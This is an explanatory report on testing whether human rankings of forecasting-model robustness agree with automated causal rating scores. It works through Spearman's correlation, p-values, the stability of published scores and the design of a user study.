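# Do people's rankings of model robustness agree with automated scoring, and how can the agreement be tested?

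## What it means for people and a scoring method to agree

Time-series forecasting models take a run of past values, such as eighty days of a share price, and predict the values that come next. An analyst can choose among many models, from classical statistical formulas to large pretrained networks, but her data will have faults, such as a zero typed by mistake, a missing day, or a stock split that halves a price overnight. She therefore wants to know how well each model predicts when its input is faulty. Researchers have built automated methods that score this property, called robustness, and rank the models from best to worst. Whether she should rely on such a ranking depends partly on whether people who look at the same models' errors would rank them the same way, and partly on whether the ranking is easier to use than the graphs behind it.

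Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Creating a Causally Grounded Rating Method*, built a scoring method of this kind and asked 26 people to rank stock-price forecasters and then judge the automated ranking. Newer forecasters have since replaced the ones they tested, but the study is still a good example of how to test agreement, because the same people answered questions about both rankings.

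### From a forecast error to a ranking

A system is any model or simple baseline being compared. Its residual is the forecast minus the true value, so a forecast of 98 for a price that turns out to be 100 has a residual of −2. A perturbation is a defined change to the input. For example, Lakkaraju and colleagues use drop-to-zero, which sets every nth value of the price series to zero to imitate a data-entry error, and value-halved, which halves every nth value. Robustness is how little a perturbation increases a system's errors.

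Some researchers define robustness more broadly. Lakkaraju (2025), in *Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens*, defines it as the ability to maintain performance under varying conditions, and includes bias between groups in the data. Under that definition, a system can score lower for forecasting one industry less accurately than another, even without any perturbation. A study participant who uses the narrow definition could therefore disagree with a score based on the broad one, without either being wrong.

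Five invented systems make the remaining terms concrete. The errors are average sizes of the residual, in dollars.

| System | Error, clean input | Error, disturbed input | Raw score (growth) | Rank | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 9 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The raw score is the number the method gives each system, here its error on disturbed input minus its error on clean input. Sorting the systems by raw score, from smallest to largest, gives the ranking C, B, E, A, D. A rating is coarser than a ranking because it groups the systems into a few levels, here 1 (best) to 3, and B and C get the same rating.

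Someone could dispute the use of subtraction even in this toy method. Dividing one error by the other instead would make B, C and E tie exactly, because each one's error grows by a third.

System D has the smallest error on clean data and the worst robustness. Real systems can also be accurate on clean data but not robust. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark of 21 forecasters on data with structural faults, includes three foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. They were near the top on clean data, where TimesFM ranked second overall on squared error, but they had the three worst robustness ratios. For the same increase in error, a smaller clean error makes the ratio worse, so the benchmark also reports the plain difference in error. The three models had the largest increases by that measure too.

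The ranking can also change with the strength of the perturbation. *EIDOS* (2026) compared the forecaster EIDOS with a rival, Chronos-2, while adding increasing random noise to the inputs. Chronos-2 had the lower error on clean inputs, and EIDOS had the lower error at the highest noise level. The developers were testing their own product, so the size of its advantage deserves some suspicion, but a reversal like this means that a robustness comparison is incomplete unless it names the perturbation and its strength. Robustness rankings are also limited in scope, because measuring how performance degrades on corrupted inputs does not uncover the biases and failures a model has on uncorrupted ones, as *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

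### Agreement, acceptance and ease

People who ask whether users "agree" with an automated ranking tend to run three questions together:

- **Agreement:** do people who see only the systems' errors reach the same order on their own?
- **Acceptance:** do people endorse the automated order once they see it?
- **Ease:** do people find it less work to compare systems from the ranking than from graphs or intervals?

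Acceptance is probably the easiest of these to obtain. A participant who has spent five minutes failing to make sense of six jagged lines may welcome any clear list, and has little basis for rejecting it. People can therefore accept an order that they would never have produced. Someone might also read the order C, B, E, A, D directly from the graphs and still mark an automated ranking with the same order as inaccurate, because a bare list doesn't show that C and B are nearly level while D is far behind.

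Ease of use is even less closely related to agreement. Participants who did not know how a list was made might well rate an alphabetical or random list of systems as highly for convenience as a careful ranking, since all of them are easy to read. There is even some reason to expect ease and agreement to move in opposite directions. When the graphs are so clear that everybody reads the same order from them, a ranking saves little effort. It helps most when the graphs confuse people, but their own rankings will then vary and agree poorly with any other ranking.

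Measured agreement can depend on what researchers ask people to do. *XForecast* (2024) studied a related problem, using automated metrics to classify written explanations of forecasts as useful or not useful. Participants first drew their own forecasts for 20 series, without an explanation and then with one. The metrics' classifications agreed with the actual improvement at a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When participants instead saw the true outcome and judged whether the explanation was useful, kappa was 0.58. With only 20 series, the difference may be noise. The researchers also kept only examples on which their two metrics agreed, which probably removed the hard cases and inflated both figures. Even so, measuring whether people approve of an explanation does not establish whether it helps them do a task, or vice versa.

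### What a match between two rankings is evidence of

If people rank models in the same order as the automated method without being taught its definition of robustness, that suggests the raw score captures what users mean by robustness. This matters because a programmer can correctly compute a score from a definition that no user cares about. But if the instructions taught participants the score's definition a few minutes earlier, a match shows only that they can apply that definition to a graph.

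People and a scoring method can share a mistake, so a match between their rankings does not show that either is correct. The clearest evidence that this could matter comes from human forecasting. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined the reasons that people in forecasting tournaments wrote for their predictions. Human judges' ratings of those reasons had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but a correlation of 0.62 with the length of the text, measured as the square root of its word count. Length was essentially unrelated to accuracy. A program that only counted words would therefore have agreed with these judges rather well, but it would have been nearly useless for identifying accurate forecasts.

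The judges did better when the researchers averaged their ratings over everything a forecaster had written. The correlation with that forecaster's accuracy was then 0.40. Rating prose is a different task from comparing error graphs, where the relevant quantity is at least visible, so these results don't show that people rank forecasting systems as badly. But a similar problem could arise with a graph of residuals, where one tall spike could both draw the participant's attention and dominate the automated score, as length did in the essays.

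With forecasting systems, an evaluator can separately check whether a robustness ranking is correct, because the true values eventually become known. The evaluator can disturb new data in the same way and see whether the systems' errors grow in the order the ranking implied. Even a large survey of users cannot replace this check.

Disagreement is harder to interpret than agreement. The participants may have misread the graphs, the score may be a poor one, or the participants may mean something by robustness that the score doesn't measure.

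### Spearman's rank correlation

To say how alike two rankings are, researchers most often use Spearman's rank correlation, which they write as ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If no two systems share a rank, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems, d is the difference between the two ranks of one system, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences over all systems. (With ties the shortcut fails, and one has to compute the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.) Squaring removes the minus signs and makes one large displacement count for more than several small ones.

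The scaling keeps ρ between −1 and 1. If two orders are identical, Σd² = 0 and ρ = 1. If they are opposite, Σd² reaches its largest possible value, n(n² − 1)/3, so the formula subtracts 2 from 1 and ρ = −1. For randomly shuffled orders, ρ averages 0.

In the same five-system example, a participant studies the systems' errors and decides that the most robust system is the one with the smallest error after the disturbance. She ranks the systems C, A, B, D, E.

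| System | Automated rank | Participant's rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 10. With n = 5 the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. She agrees with the method about the best system and partly about the rest.

A second participant takes "robust" to mean dependable in normal use and ranks the models by their error on clean input: D, A, C, B, E. The same arithmetic gives Σd² = 32 and ρ = −0.6, so his ranking is mostly opposite to the automated one. Both participants read the numbers correctly but ranked the models on something other than what the score measures. Carelessness could also produce a low ρ, so ρ alone cannot show why the rankings differ.

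### p-values and confidence intervals

Any figure from a small group of people could be partly due to chance. Researchers usually judge this with a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, describes the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model normally includes a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect.

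Suppose ten people compare systems once from graphs and once from a ranking, and eight say the ranking was easier. If the format made no difference, each answer would be like a fair coin toss. The probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses is 56/1024, or about 0.055, which is the p-value.

This test is one-sided because it counts only results that favour the ranking. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, where eight or more people name the graphs, and this doubles the p-value to about 0.11. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, reject the common rule that one should always use two-sided p-values. If the question has a direction, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one, a one-sided value is appropriate, provided that the researchers state that they used it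 and why. They must choose the direction before seeing the data, because choosing it to match the answers halves the p-value without adding any evidence.

A p-value of 0.055 is calculated by assuming that the format makes no difference, so it does not mean there is a 5.5% chance that this assumption is true. A large p-value does not show that two formats are equally easy either, because ten people may be too few to reveal a difference. Greenland and colleagues add that the calculation also depends on every other assumption in the model. For example, if the ten participants talked to each other, their answers were not independent, and a small p-value could reflect the conversation.

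For most purposes, a confidence interval is more informative. One way to build it is to test every possible value of the quantity and keep those the test does not reject at a chosen significance level. In the example, the quantity is the share of all users who would find the ranking easier. Keeping every share with a two-sided p-value above 0.05 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. The result of eight out of ten is therefore compatible with both a slight majority for the graphs and near-unanimity for the ranking.

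The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. If researchers repeated valid studies many times and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value; any single interval either contains it or does not. Even trained people often misunderstand this. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found that people in every group misread both p-values and intervals.

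The usual null hypothesis for a rank correlation ρ is that the two orders are unrelated, and a small p-value is evidence against only that. People could produce a small p-value by recognising one very weak system and placing the others almost at random, so a reader who wants to know how good the agreement is needs the size of ρ and its confidence interval.

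## Making the automated ranking and checking that it is stable

Comparing people's rankings with an automated one means little if the automated ranking would change the next time it was made. Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025) first presented their rating method in *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness*, with nine systems and three perturbations. The later edition, *Creating a Causally Grounded Rating Method*, has eleven systems and six perturbations. Both editions print the raw scores, so a reader can check how consistent the method is.

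Six of the nine systems in the earlier edition are pretrained models. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3-vision are general-purpose models that accept text and images. Each counts as two systems, one given the prices only as numbers and one also given a line plot. MOMENT and Chronos are models pretrained on time series. The other three systems are baselines: ARIMA, a classical formula that predicts from recent values and errors; a random system that draws prices from each company's usual range; and a biased system whose errors the researchers fixed in advance for each company, whatever the input.

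### From disturbed prices to the largest residual

The data are about a year of daily share prices for six companies, two each from technology, pharmaceuticals and financial services. A system receives a window of 80 consecutive prices and predicts the next 20. The researchers' code alters every 80th price, so each window contains exactly one altered price, and each company has only about four in the year. Besides drop-to-zero and value-halved, the earlier edition has a third perturbation that replaces the price with a blank.

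For each window, the method keeps only the largest of the 20 residuals, R^max. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the maximum to show a system's worst behaviour, but this means that one bad day out of 20 determines the result. The paper's residual keeps its sign, so the largest one is the worst overestimate. A false zero seems more likely to lower a forecast than raise it, so an implementer who wants large underestimates to count would need to take absolute values before finding the maximum.

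### What the three raw scores isolate

The average perturbation effect (APE) is the score closest to the definition of robustness as small growth in error:

APE = |E[R^max | do(P = i)] − E[R^max | do(P = 0)]|

Here E is an average over windows, P = i is the chosen perturbation and P = 0 is clean input. The notation do(...) comes from causal inference and means the researcher sets the perturbation instead of finding it in the data. If a system's largest residual averages $12 on clean windows and $19 on perturbed ones, its APE is 7.

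The outer absolute value bars discard the sign, so a perturbation that shrank the error by 7 would also give an APE of 7. The error did shrink in one case in the earlier edition, where Gemini with plots had an average percentage error (on a scale from 0 to 2) of 0.095 on clean input and 0.067 under drop-to-zero. A false zero is unlikely to improve a forecast, and it is more plausible that something went wrong in the clean run. Repeated runs could settle this, but the paper does not state how many runs each result is based on, as its own reproducibility checklist acknowledges.

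APE is meant to measure only the harm caused by the perturbation, and the main threat to that is confounding. A confounder affects both which windows are disturbed and how large the errors are. Suppose a forecaster's largest residual averages $40 for an expensive share and $10 for a cheap one, and a perturbation changes neither. The sample contains 20 disturbed and 10 clean windows of the expensive share, and 10 of each for the cheap share. The average is then $30 across the disturbed windows and $25 across the clean ones. The perturbation appears to add $5 to the error, but the whole difference arises because the expensive share makes up two-thirds of the disturbed windows and only half of the clean ones.

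Lakkaraju and colleagues create this situation on purpose, because real faults may also affect some companies or industries more than others. They draw samples in which one company or industry is twice as likely to appear disturbed as clean. They then correct for the imbalance with propensity score matching, which pairs disturbed windows with clean windows that had the same estimated probability of disturbance. In the example, matching by company compares each share only with itself, and the apparent $5 effect disappears.

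The matching-based confounding score records the size of that correction:

PIE % = | |APE before matching| − |APE after matching| | × 100

The example gives |5 − 0| × 100 = 500. Despite the percent sign, the score is an amount in dollars multiplied by 100. It is meant to isolate how much the company or industry would bias a naive comparison of disturbed and clean windows. A system can have a high PIE % even when the perturbation hardly affects it, as in this example.

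The weighted rejection score (WRS) ignores the effect of the perturbation and asks whether a system's errors differ between groups when everyone's data receive the same treatment. For three industries there are three pairs, and the method runs a t-test (a standard test for a difference between two averages) on the largest residuals of each pair, at three confidence levels:

WRS = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the number of pairs that differ at level i, and the weights wᵢ are 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for confidence levels of 95%, 75% and 60%. A high score means that the system serves some industries worse than others. The same calculation for companies looks for differences within an industry.

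The published values do not fit these weights. Any sum of 1s, 0.8s and 0.6s has an even digit after the decimal point, yet many systems have a WRS of 5.9 or 6.9. Weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 would produce both numbers, so a misprint is possible. It would be safer to recompute the score before reusing it. The score is also too coarse to rank many systems. Under value-halved, six of the nine have an industry WRS of 4.6 and the other three have 6.9.

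### Sorting and splitting into levels

For APE, the method uses the largest value across the samples (three for industry, six for company) as the raw score. It then sorts the systems and divides the list into L levels, where the user chooses L. The published ratings use L = 3, and level 1 is the best.

The nine systems are split into three levels of three, regardless of the gaps between their scores. Under drop-to-zero with industry as the confounder, Chronos scores 14.69 and receives level 1, while Phi-3 with plots scores 17.41 and receives level 2. The random system at 48.80 and the biased system at 101.31 share level 3. A reader who saw only the levels would think that Chronos and Phi-3 with plots differ more than the two baselines do.

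Dividing the range of scores into three equal intervals would fix this case. But one extreme score, 101.31, stretches the range so far that six systems would fall in level 1, including Gemini with plots at 2.50 and Phi-3 without plots at 26.50.

Levels also depend on which other systems are in the comparison. Under value-halved, Chronos has an industry WRS of 6.9 in both editions, but its level changes from 2 to 3 because the later edition added a forecaster with a score of 5.9, which created a new middle level. A participant who is asked whether that rating is "accurate" would be judging the choice of competitors as well as Chronos.

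For their user study, Lakkaraju and colleagues converted ratings into rankings of six systems. The ratings have only three levels, so some systems must tie. A researcher who repeats the study has to decide whether to show the ties or order the systems by raw score.

### The ranking compared with itself

The method produces one APE ranking with industry as the confounder and another with company. Both are meant to measure how much the same perturbation harms the same systems, so they should be similar. The correlations in this comparison were calculated for this report from the published scores, and neither edition includes them. The table gives the full calculation for drop-to-zero in the earlier edition.

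| System | APE (industry) | Rank | APE (company) | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with plots | 2.50 | 1 | 9.49 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Gemini, numbers only | 11.75 | 2 | 10.41 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Chronos | 14.69 | 3 | 6.31 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3 with plots | 17.41 | 4 | 15.57 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| MOMENT | 19.94 | 5 | 15.33 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3, numbers only | 26.50 | 6 | 23.99 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
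| Random | 48.80 | 7 | 15.36 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ARIMA | 61.87 | 8 | 59.80 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| Biased | 101.31 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 64 |

The squared differences add up to 88. With nine systems, Spearman's formula gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 88)/(9 × 80) = 1 − 528/720 ≈ 0.27. The same calculation for other pairs of rankings gives:

| Rankings compared | Drop-to-zero | Value-halved |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and company, nine systems | 0.27 | 0.12 |
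| Industry and company, without the biased system | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Earlier and later edition, industry | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Earlier and later edition, company | 0.92 | 0.22 |

The biased system accounts for most of the disagreement between matching by industry and matching by company. It moves from last place under industry matching to first under company matching, and this move contributes 64 of the 88. Although it is an artificial baseline, it is one of the few systems for which the right answer is known in advance. Its errors do not depend on the input, so no perturbation can affect them and its APE should be 0. Matching by company gives 0, but matching by industry gives 101.31 because it can pair a disturbed Meta window with a clean Google window, and the researchers assigned the biased system a residual of 0 for Meta and 200 for Google.

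The industry version therefore fails a test that the company version passes. Differences between companies in the same industry presumably affect the real forecasters' industry scores too, though less. Removing the biased system raises the correlation to 0.81, which fairly describes how similarly the two versions order the remaining systems, but it doesn't correct the industry scores. The biased system also shows that a system can come first for robustness on the company score by ignoring its input, however useless its forecasts are.

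The comparison between editions is more troubling, because the APE scores changed, sometimes a great deal, even though the forecasts seem to be identical. For all nine shared systems, average accuracy under clean input and the three shared perturbations matches to the last printed digit. Yet with blanks as the perturbation and industry as the confounder, MOMENT's score fell from 31.36 to 3.60, which moved it from sixth place to first among the nine. The most likely cause is the sampling of windows, a random step between the forecasts and the score. A change in the matching procedure could also explain the difference.

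Under value-halved with company as the confounder, the correlation between the two editions is only 0.22. Even this overstates the agreement, because the biased system ranks first in both editions by construction. The correlation for the other eight systems is −0.12.

The random system gives a rough idea of the noise. Its average percentage error is 0.829 on clean input and 0.830 under each perturbation, so the perturbations hardly affect it. Yet its company-matched APE in the earlier edition is 15.36 under drop-to-zero and 17.61 under value-halved, more than twice the corresponding scores of Chronos. Random predictions vary more than real ones, so the scores of real forecasters are probably less noisy than those of the random system. Taking the maximum over six samples adds to the problem, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

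### Why an unstable score limits agreement with people

No group of participants can agree closely with a ranking that is partly an accident of sampling. An old result in measurement theory, the attenuation formula, makes this rough limit explicit. If two measures contain independent random errors, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Suppose people are perfectly consistent and would agree completely with an error-free version of the score. If the score's reliability is 0.92, the expected agreement is about 0.96. If its reliability is 0.22, the expected agreement is only about 0.47. The formula was not designed for ranks of nine systems, and two editions are a poor substitute for proper repeated measurements, so these figures only indicate the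 size of the problem.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found that participants agreed with the automated ranking much less under value-halved than under drop-to-zero. The score is also less consistent under value-halved in every row of the table above. The lower agreement could therefore be due to an unstable score rather than to people finding the halved values harder to notice. There isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right, because there are only two perturbations to compare and participants saw six systems instead of nine. The description of the user study also doesn't name the confounder used for the ranking that participants saw, and a different confounder could have changed the order they were judging.

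Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can check whether the automated ranking is stable by redrawing the samples many times from the same forecasts, recomputing the ranking each time, and recording the range of ranks each system occupies. If two systems keep changing places, she should show them as tied or leave one out of the study. Otherwise she will count participants as wrong for reversing a pair that the automated method cannot reliably order.

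### How newer benchmarks handle stability

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on CaFE, their benchmark for pretrained forecasters. CaFE strengthens an existing feature of a real series, such as the slope of its trend, by a randomly drawn factor. The researchers regenerated the test cases with ten random seeds (starting points for the random draws) and compared the resulting rankings. On the short-horizon tasks, the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two seeds was 0.987, and on the medium and long horizons the rankings did not change.

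If the average ρ of 0.987 refers to the seven pretrained models whose scores the researchers list, it corresponds to about one swap of neighbouring models in every three pairs of runs, since a single swap would lower ρ from 1 to 0.964. The scores also varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.57% of the mean for forecast error.

The reruns changed only the random strength of the alterations, so they are comparable to redrawing the samples for APE. They are weak evidence of what would happen if the researchers changed the measure, as a switch from industry to company does. CaFE's results suggest that such choices matter more than the seed. TimesFM 3.0 had the lowest forecast error on at least five of the eight features in every set of tasks. But when Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the forecast followed a strengthened trend, the best system in every set was a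 baseline that extends a straight line. Forecast length also mattered. The model Toto 2.0 had an average rank for forecast error of 2.1 on short horizons and 5.4 on long ones.

Ten matching reruns show that a ranking is stable, but not that it is useful. Zhang and colleagues tested usefulness by recommending three models for datasets they had held back. Recommendations based on ordinary error included the best model in 138 of 211 cases, and those based on the response to structural changes did so in 145, a small gain.

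*TS-Fault* avoids the confounding problem by having each model forecast a clean window and a faulty copy of it, then comparing both forecasts with the same true future values. Differences between companies or datasets cancel because every window is its own control. Lakkaraju and colleagues could do the same, since their code disturbs a copy of the full price series. The biased system would then score exactly 0 without matching. This score could not be used to study faults that fall unevenly across companies, but they could use a separate score for that.

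*TS-Fault* mainly claims that models with better accuracy on clean data tend to be less robust. Its published ranks for 21 models give a Spearman correlation of about −0.54 between clean accuracy and robustness (this and the next two correlations were calculated for this report). But the robustness ranks are based on relative growth in error, so the same increase in error counts more against a model with a small clean error. Ranking the models' robustness by the published average ratio gives −0.48, while ranking it by the average difference gives 0.04, or practically no relationship.

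The two averages also weight the datasets differently, so division may not explain the whole change. Still, the headline finding is weaker than it first appears, because it disappears when one subtracts instead of dividing. Clean accuracy remains a poor guide to robustness under these faults, since a correlation near zero is no more helpful to someone choosing a model than a negative one. Anyone designing a user study must also choose between differences and ratios, because participants who look at graphs of residuals in dollars probably see differences more readily.

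### What changing the recorded values leaves out

A more basic objection to perturbation tests, which gained support in 2026, is that changing an observed value does not control the process that generated the data. Replacing a price with zero does not change the market that produced it. The test therefore cannot show how a forecaster would perform if the market changed, for example if two share prices stopped moving together.

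*TS-Fault* offers evidence that the distinction matters. Its observation-level faults, such as a brief spike, corrupt the recorded data but not the underlying process. Its mechanism-level faults imitate a change in the process, for example by giving the series a new trend and hiding data around the transition. Under observation-level faults, no model's typical error grew by more than 18%, and the ranking stayed close to the one on clean data. Under mechanism-level faults, the ranking changed, and these faults produced every catastrophic failure (an error at least ten times the clean one). Drop-to-zero belongs with the observation-level faults, so a good score on it is little evidence of how a model handles mechanism-level faults.

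The objection misses the purpose of the drop-to-zero test, though, which is to simulate a recording error. When a clerk types a zero by mistake, only the record changes, not the market, so altering the record reproduces the fault exactly. The do(...) in the formula for APE is likewise legitimate, because the researcher does set the input. The test can show only that the forecaster tolerates this error in its data.

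The objection is stronger against value-halved. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that it may reflect events such as stock splits, but a split halves the price from that day on, while the perturbation halves it for only one day. A forecaster could handle a one-day drop well and still fail after a real split. Researchers should describe the perturbation to participants as an isolated recording error, or replace it with a lasting change.

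The objection still partly applies even to the mechanism-level faults in *TS-Fault*, because the benchmark alters only the history and keeps the original future as the correct answer. If a series appears to enter a new regime, a forecaster that follows the new regime scores worse, although it might be right after a real change. Two older kinds of network, LSTM and GRU, ranked only 14th and 12th of 21 on clean data, but their errors barely grew under the faults. This may be because they respond weakly to recent values, which helps in this test but would hurt when the change is real.

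CaFE comes closer, because it alters the history and the future together and measures whether the forecast changes as the future does. An exact response scores 0, and a forecast that ignores the change scores 1. CaFE can therefore distinguish a forecaster that copes with change from one that fails to react to it, but APE cannot. The altered series are still built from components that the researchers estimated from recorded data, so they are only as realistic as those estimates. This is probably a larger problem for share prices than for electricity demand, which has regular daily and weekly cycles to estimate.

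## Collecting rankings from people

Once the automated ranking is stable, a researcher needs people's rankings to compare with it. She has to decide what to show people, how they should answer, and how to combine their answers into one ranking. Any of these decisions can change the measured agreement even if nobody's opinion of the systems changes. The user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues is a useful starting point, though a repeat should do some things differently.

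### What the 26 participants did

Twenty-six people from academia and industry took part over two weeks. The researchers explained the main concepts to them: robustness, fairness (the absence of statistical bias), and three measures of error (the maximum residual, the mean and the standard deviation). The participants worked through four panels.

| Panel | What participants saw | What they answered |
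|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | No systems | Their knowledge of time series and of financial data |
| Fairness | Graphs of residuals for six systems and an ideal one, with means and standard deviations | Their own ranking, then three five-point questions |
| Robustness, drop-to-zero | Systems under this perturbation | Similar questions |
| Robustness, value-halved | Systems under this perturbation | Similar questions |

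In the fairness panel, participants first ranked the systems from the graphs and rated how difficult that was. The researchers then showed them the automated ranking, and participants rated how accurate they thought it was and how difficult it was to compare the systems with its help. The robustness panels followed the same pattern.

Asking for the participant's own ranking first was a good decision, because someone who has already seen a ranking may repeat it. But the protection is incomplete if the same six systems appeared in every panel, because a participant who reached the last ranking task would already have seen two automated rankings of them.

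Answers to the first two questions, which appear to be the self-assessment, averaged 3.2 and 2.8 out of 5, so the group rated its own expertise as moderate. The later edition of the paper links to the complete questionnaire, which is a good starting point for anyone repeating the study.

### What the published description leaves open

Lakkaraju and colleagues don't say which confounder or raw score they used for the robustness rankings shown in their user study. Under value-halved with company as the confounder, Phi-3 with plots has the worst APE of nine systems in the earlier edition and the second best of eleven in the later one. But both editions report the same user-study results, so those results cannot validate both sets of scores.

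The description also omits the names of the six systems and whether the robustness graphs included errors on clean input. If they didn't, participants couldn't see how much the errors grew. Even a careful participant would have to rank the systems by their error on disturbed input, like the participant in the five-system example whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.5 with the automated one.

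In the fairness panel, the participants' rankings and the automated ranking may have been based on different data. Participants saw errors for technology and pharmaceutical shares, while the published industry score for fairness also covers financial services. If the displayed ranking came from that score, a participant could have read every graph correctly and still disagreed with the ranking.

Including an ideal system in the correlation inflates ρ, because people and the automated method can both be expected to rank it first. Suppose a participant's ranking of six real systems is almost unrelated to the automated ranking, with Σd² = 34 and ρ = 0.03. Adding an ideal system that both rank first leaves Σd² unchanged but raises ρ to 1 − 204/336 = 0.39. An ideal system is a good check on whether participants are paying attention, but researchers should leave it out of the correlation.

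It is also unclear how the researchers turned 26 individual rankings into one correlation per panel. They could have averaged 26 separate correlations, or built a consensus ranking and compared only that with the automated one. They report a ρ of 0.91 for drop-to-zero. Without ties, two rankings of six systems can give 0.94 or 0.89 but nothing in between, and two rankings of seven can give 0.93 or 0.89, so the calculation must have involved ties or averaging. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that they collected all answers on a five-point scale. If that included the rankings, at least two of the six systems had to share a place.

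### What to show participants

Raw forecasts drawn over the true prices are closest to what an analyst sees at work. She has to judge the errors herself, so a match between her ranking and the automated one is strong evidence that the score captures something she cares about. However, comparing six systems takes at least twelve graphs, one with clean input and one with disturbed input for each system, and participants who get tired give noisy rankings.

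With graphs of residuals, participants don't have to subtract one line from another. But the researcher's choice of vertical scale affects the ranking. A shared scale large enough for the biased baseline's huge residuals makes it hard to see the difference between systems whose errors are $5 and $10. If every graph has its own scale, a system with tiny errors can look as jagged as one with huge errors. A shared scale without the biased baseline avoids both problems.

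Summary numbers are the easiest to use but the weakest basis for a test of agreement. A participant who has each system's mean error can ignore the graphs and sort the numbers. If the automated score also comes from average errors, she is ranking the systems in much the same way as the score does. In the five-system example, anyone who saw the column for growth in error could reproduce the automated order exactly, which would show only that people can sort numbers. The 2025 participants could see means and standard deviations, and they had just learned about the maximum residual, which APE averages. Some of their agreement with the method may have come from this help.

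For a new study, the best default is probably to show residuals on clean and disturbed input side by side, on the same scale and without summary numbers. The researcher can show the numbers to a randomly chosen subset of participants. If agreement is much higher in that subset, the numbers caused the difference.

### Rankings, pairs and grades

A full ranking is the quickest way to get a complete order from each person. It is also demanding, because ranking six systems decides 15 pairwise comparisons at once, and participants probably think least about the middle places. The instructions also need to make clear which end of the ranking is best. Lakkaraju and colleagues asked for an order from least to most fair, while level 1 is the best in their own ratings. If two of 26 participants reversed otherwise perfect rankings, the average ρ would fall from 1 to 0.85.

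Pairwise choices are simpler for participants than a full ranking because they only have to pick the more robust of two systems. Eleven systems make 55 pairs, but one participant doesn't have to judge them all. Researchers can also detect inconsistency that a full ranking hides. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is either guessing or using a different criterion each time. A researcher who finds many such cycles should doubt that the material is readable.

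When grading, participants rate one system at a time on a scale. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a version of this for comparing language models, because ranking long responses may be hard in practice. Two models answer the same prompt, and the participant sees and rates only one of the answers, chosen at random. The analysis uses that rating together with the features of both answers.

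The same design would work for forecasters. Participants are assigned to systems at random, so a difference in average grades cannot come from assigning the harsher judges to one system. The design needs more participants, however, because one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and these differences no longer cancel within each participant. I expect a full ranking to remain practical for six systems, but comparing pairs is easier for eleven or more.

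Researchers should usually allow ties. People forced to order two systems that look alike will guess, and with six systems, even one swap of neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.94. However, some participants will use ties to avoid the work. One remedy is to accept the tie, ask which system the person would pick if they had to, and record both answers.

### Defining robustness and choosing participants

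A researcher can first ask participants an open question, such as which systems they would rely on when the data may contain mistakes, then give them the score's definition and ask for a second ranking. The open question comes first because agreement with the score means less once participants know its definition. If agreement starts low but rises after they see the definition, this suggests that they can read the graphs but care about something else, such as the size of the error after the fault. If agreement stays low, the problem is more likely to be with the graphs or the score.

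Whether people's rankings agree with automated scoring depends on who does the ranking. *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)* (Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava, 2025) argues that existing methods of explaining AI largely serve developers, not affected users or regulators. A study can have the same weakness if its participants are mostly people who build models. The 2025 study was meant to help stakeholders such as investors and analysts, but its description of participants as from "academia and industry" could fit almost any group of professionals. A new study should recruit people who choose or rely on forecasts, and test their skill with a short task, such as reading the largest error from a graph, instead of asking them to rate themselves.

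Such people could also be asked which system they would use, and their choice could then be checked on new data. *Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens* defines usability as whether the method helps users understand model behaviour so that they can select a model. The published description of the 2025 study mentions no task in which participants selected one.

### Checking the questionnaire scales

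Researchers need to show that a five-point scale measures what they intend it to measure. *On a Scale of 1 to 5* (2025), a workshop paper on the reliability of AI user studies, calls for validated scales of how users perceive AI systems. Validating a scale includes checking that people give similar answers when asked again and that their answers change when what they are rating changes.

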